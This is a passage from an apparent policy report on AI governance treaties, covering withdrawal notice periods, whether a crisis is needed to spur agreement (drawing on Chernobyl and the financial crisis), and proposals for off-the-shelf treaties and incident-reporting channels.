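A member might also leave in order to race. It would already have its data centres, so only the notice period would delay it. The other members would have four months to negotiate, stop chip deliveries or prepare to respond, and a year would be much safer. The treaty could require a year's notice, reduced to four months only if its inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a large enough site. It could also let inspectors keep checking any chips that a departing member had received under the agreement.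 Finke himself would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, but the United States and China would be unlikely to sign without one.

### Whether it will take a crisis

Many of these clauses could be drafted now. But in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argued that governments may not negotiate them until something goes badly wrong. They wrote that the United States had no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements, and that China couldn't accept outside access to its companies' model weights and training processes. A crisis might change this by making inaction worse for them than cooperating.

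Wilkinson and colleagues' best example is Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries, and it was in force by the end of October. They could move that fast because the IAEA already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments similarly created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. The response to Covid-19 was far more disjointed, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as a warning.

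These cases show that a crisis can help, but Wilkinson and colleagues chose most of them because new rules followed. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a modest test of whether a crisis helps. By December it had contributed to several declarations, a planned incident channel and a voluntary American accord, but none of these places binding limits on developers, perhaps because the attack did too little damage. A worse incident might also make governments less willing to cooperate, for instance if Washington blamed a Chinese model and imposed sanctions, and a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to negotiate afterwards.

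Preparing for a crisis is still sensible because drafting a treaty takes little effort. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write "off-the-shelf" treaties with agreed red lines, give safety institutes formal emergency powers, and set up ways to shut models down. Chatham House would leave enforcement and limits on sovereignty to be settled when governments approve the text. That would make drafting easier, but verification most needs an early start because inspectors need equipment that takes years to develop.

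Others think the existing warnings are reason enough to begin. In September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. If governments took that advice, an agreement on reporting incidents would be the easiest place to start, because Washington and Beijing have already promised a channel for such reports and the American president could sign the agreement without Senate approval.
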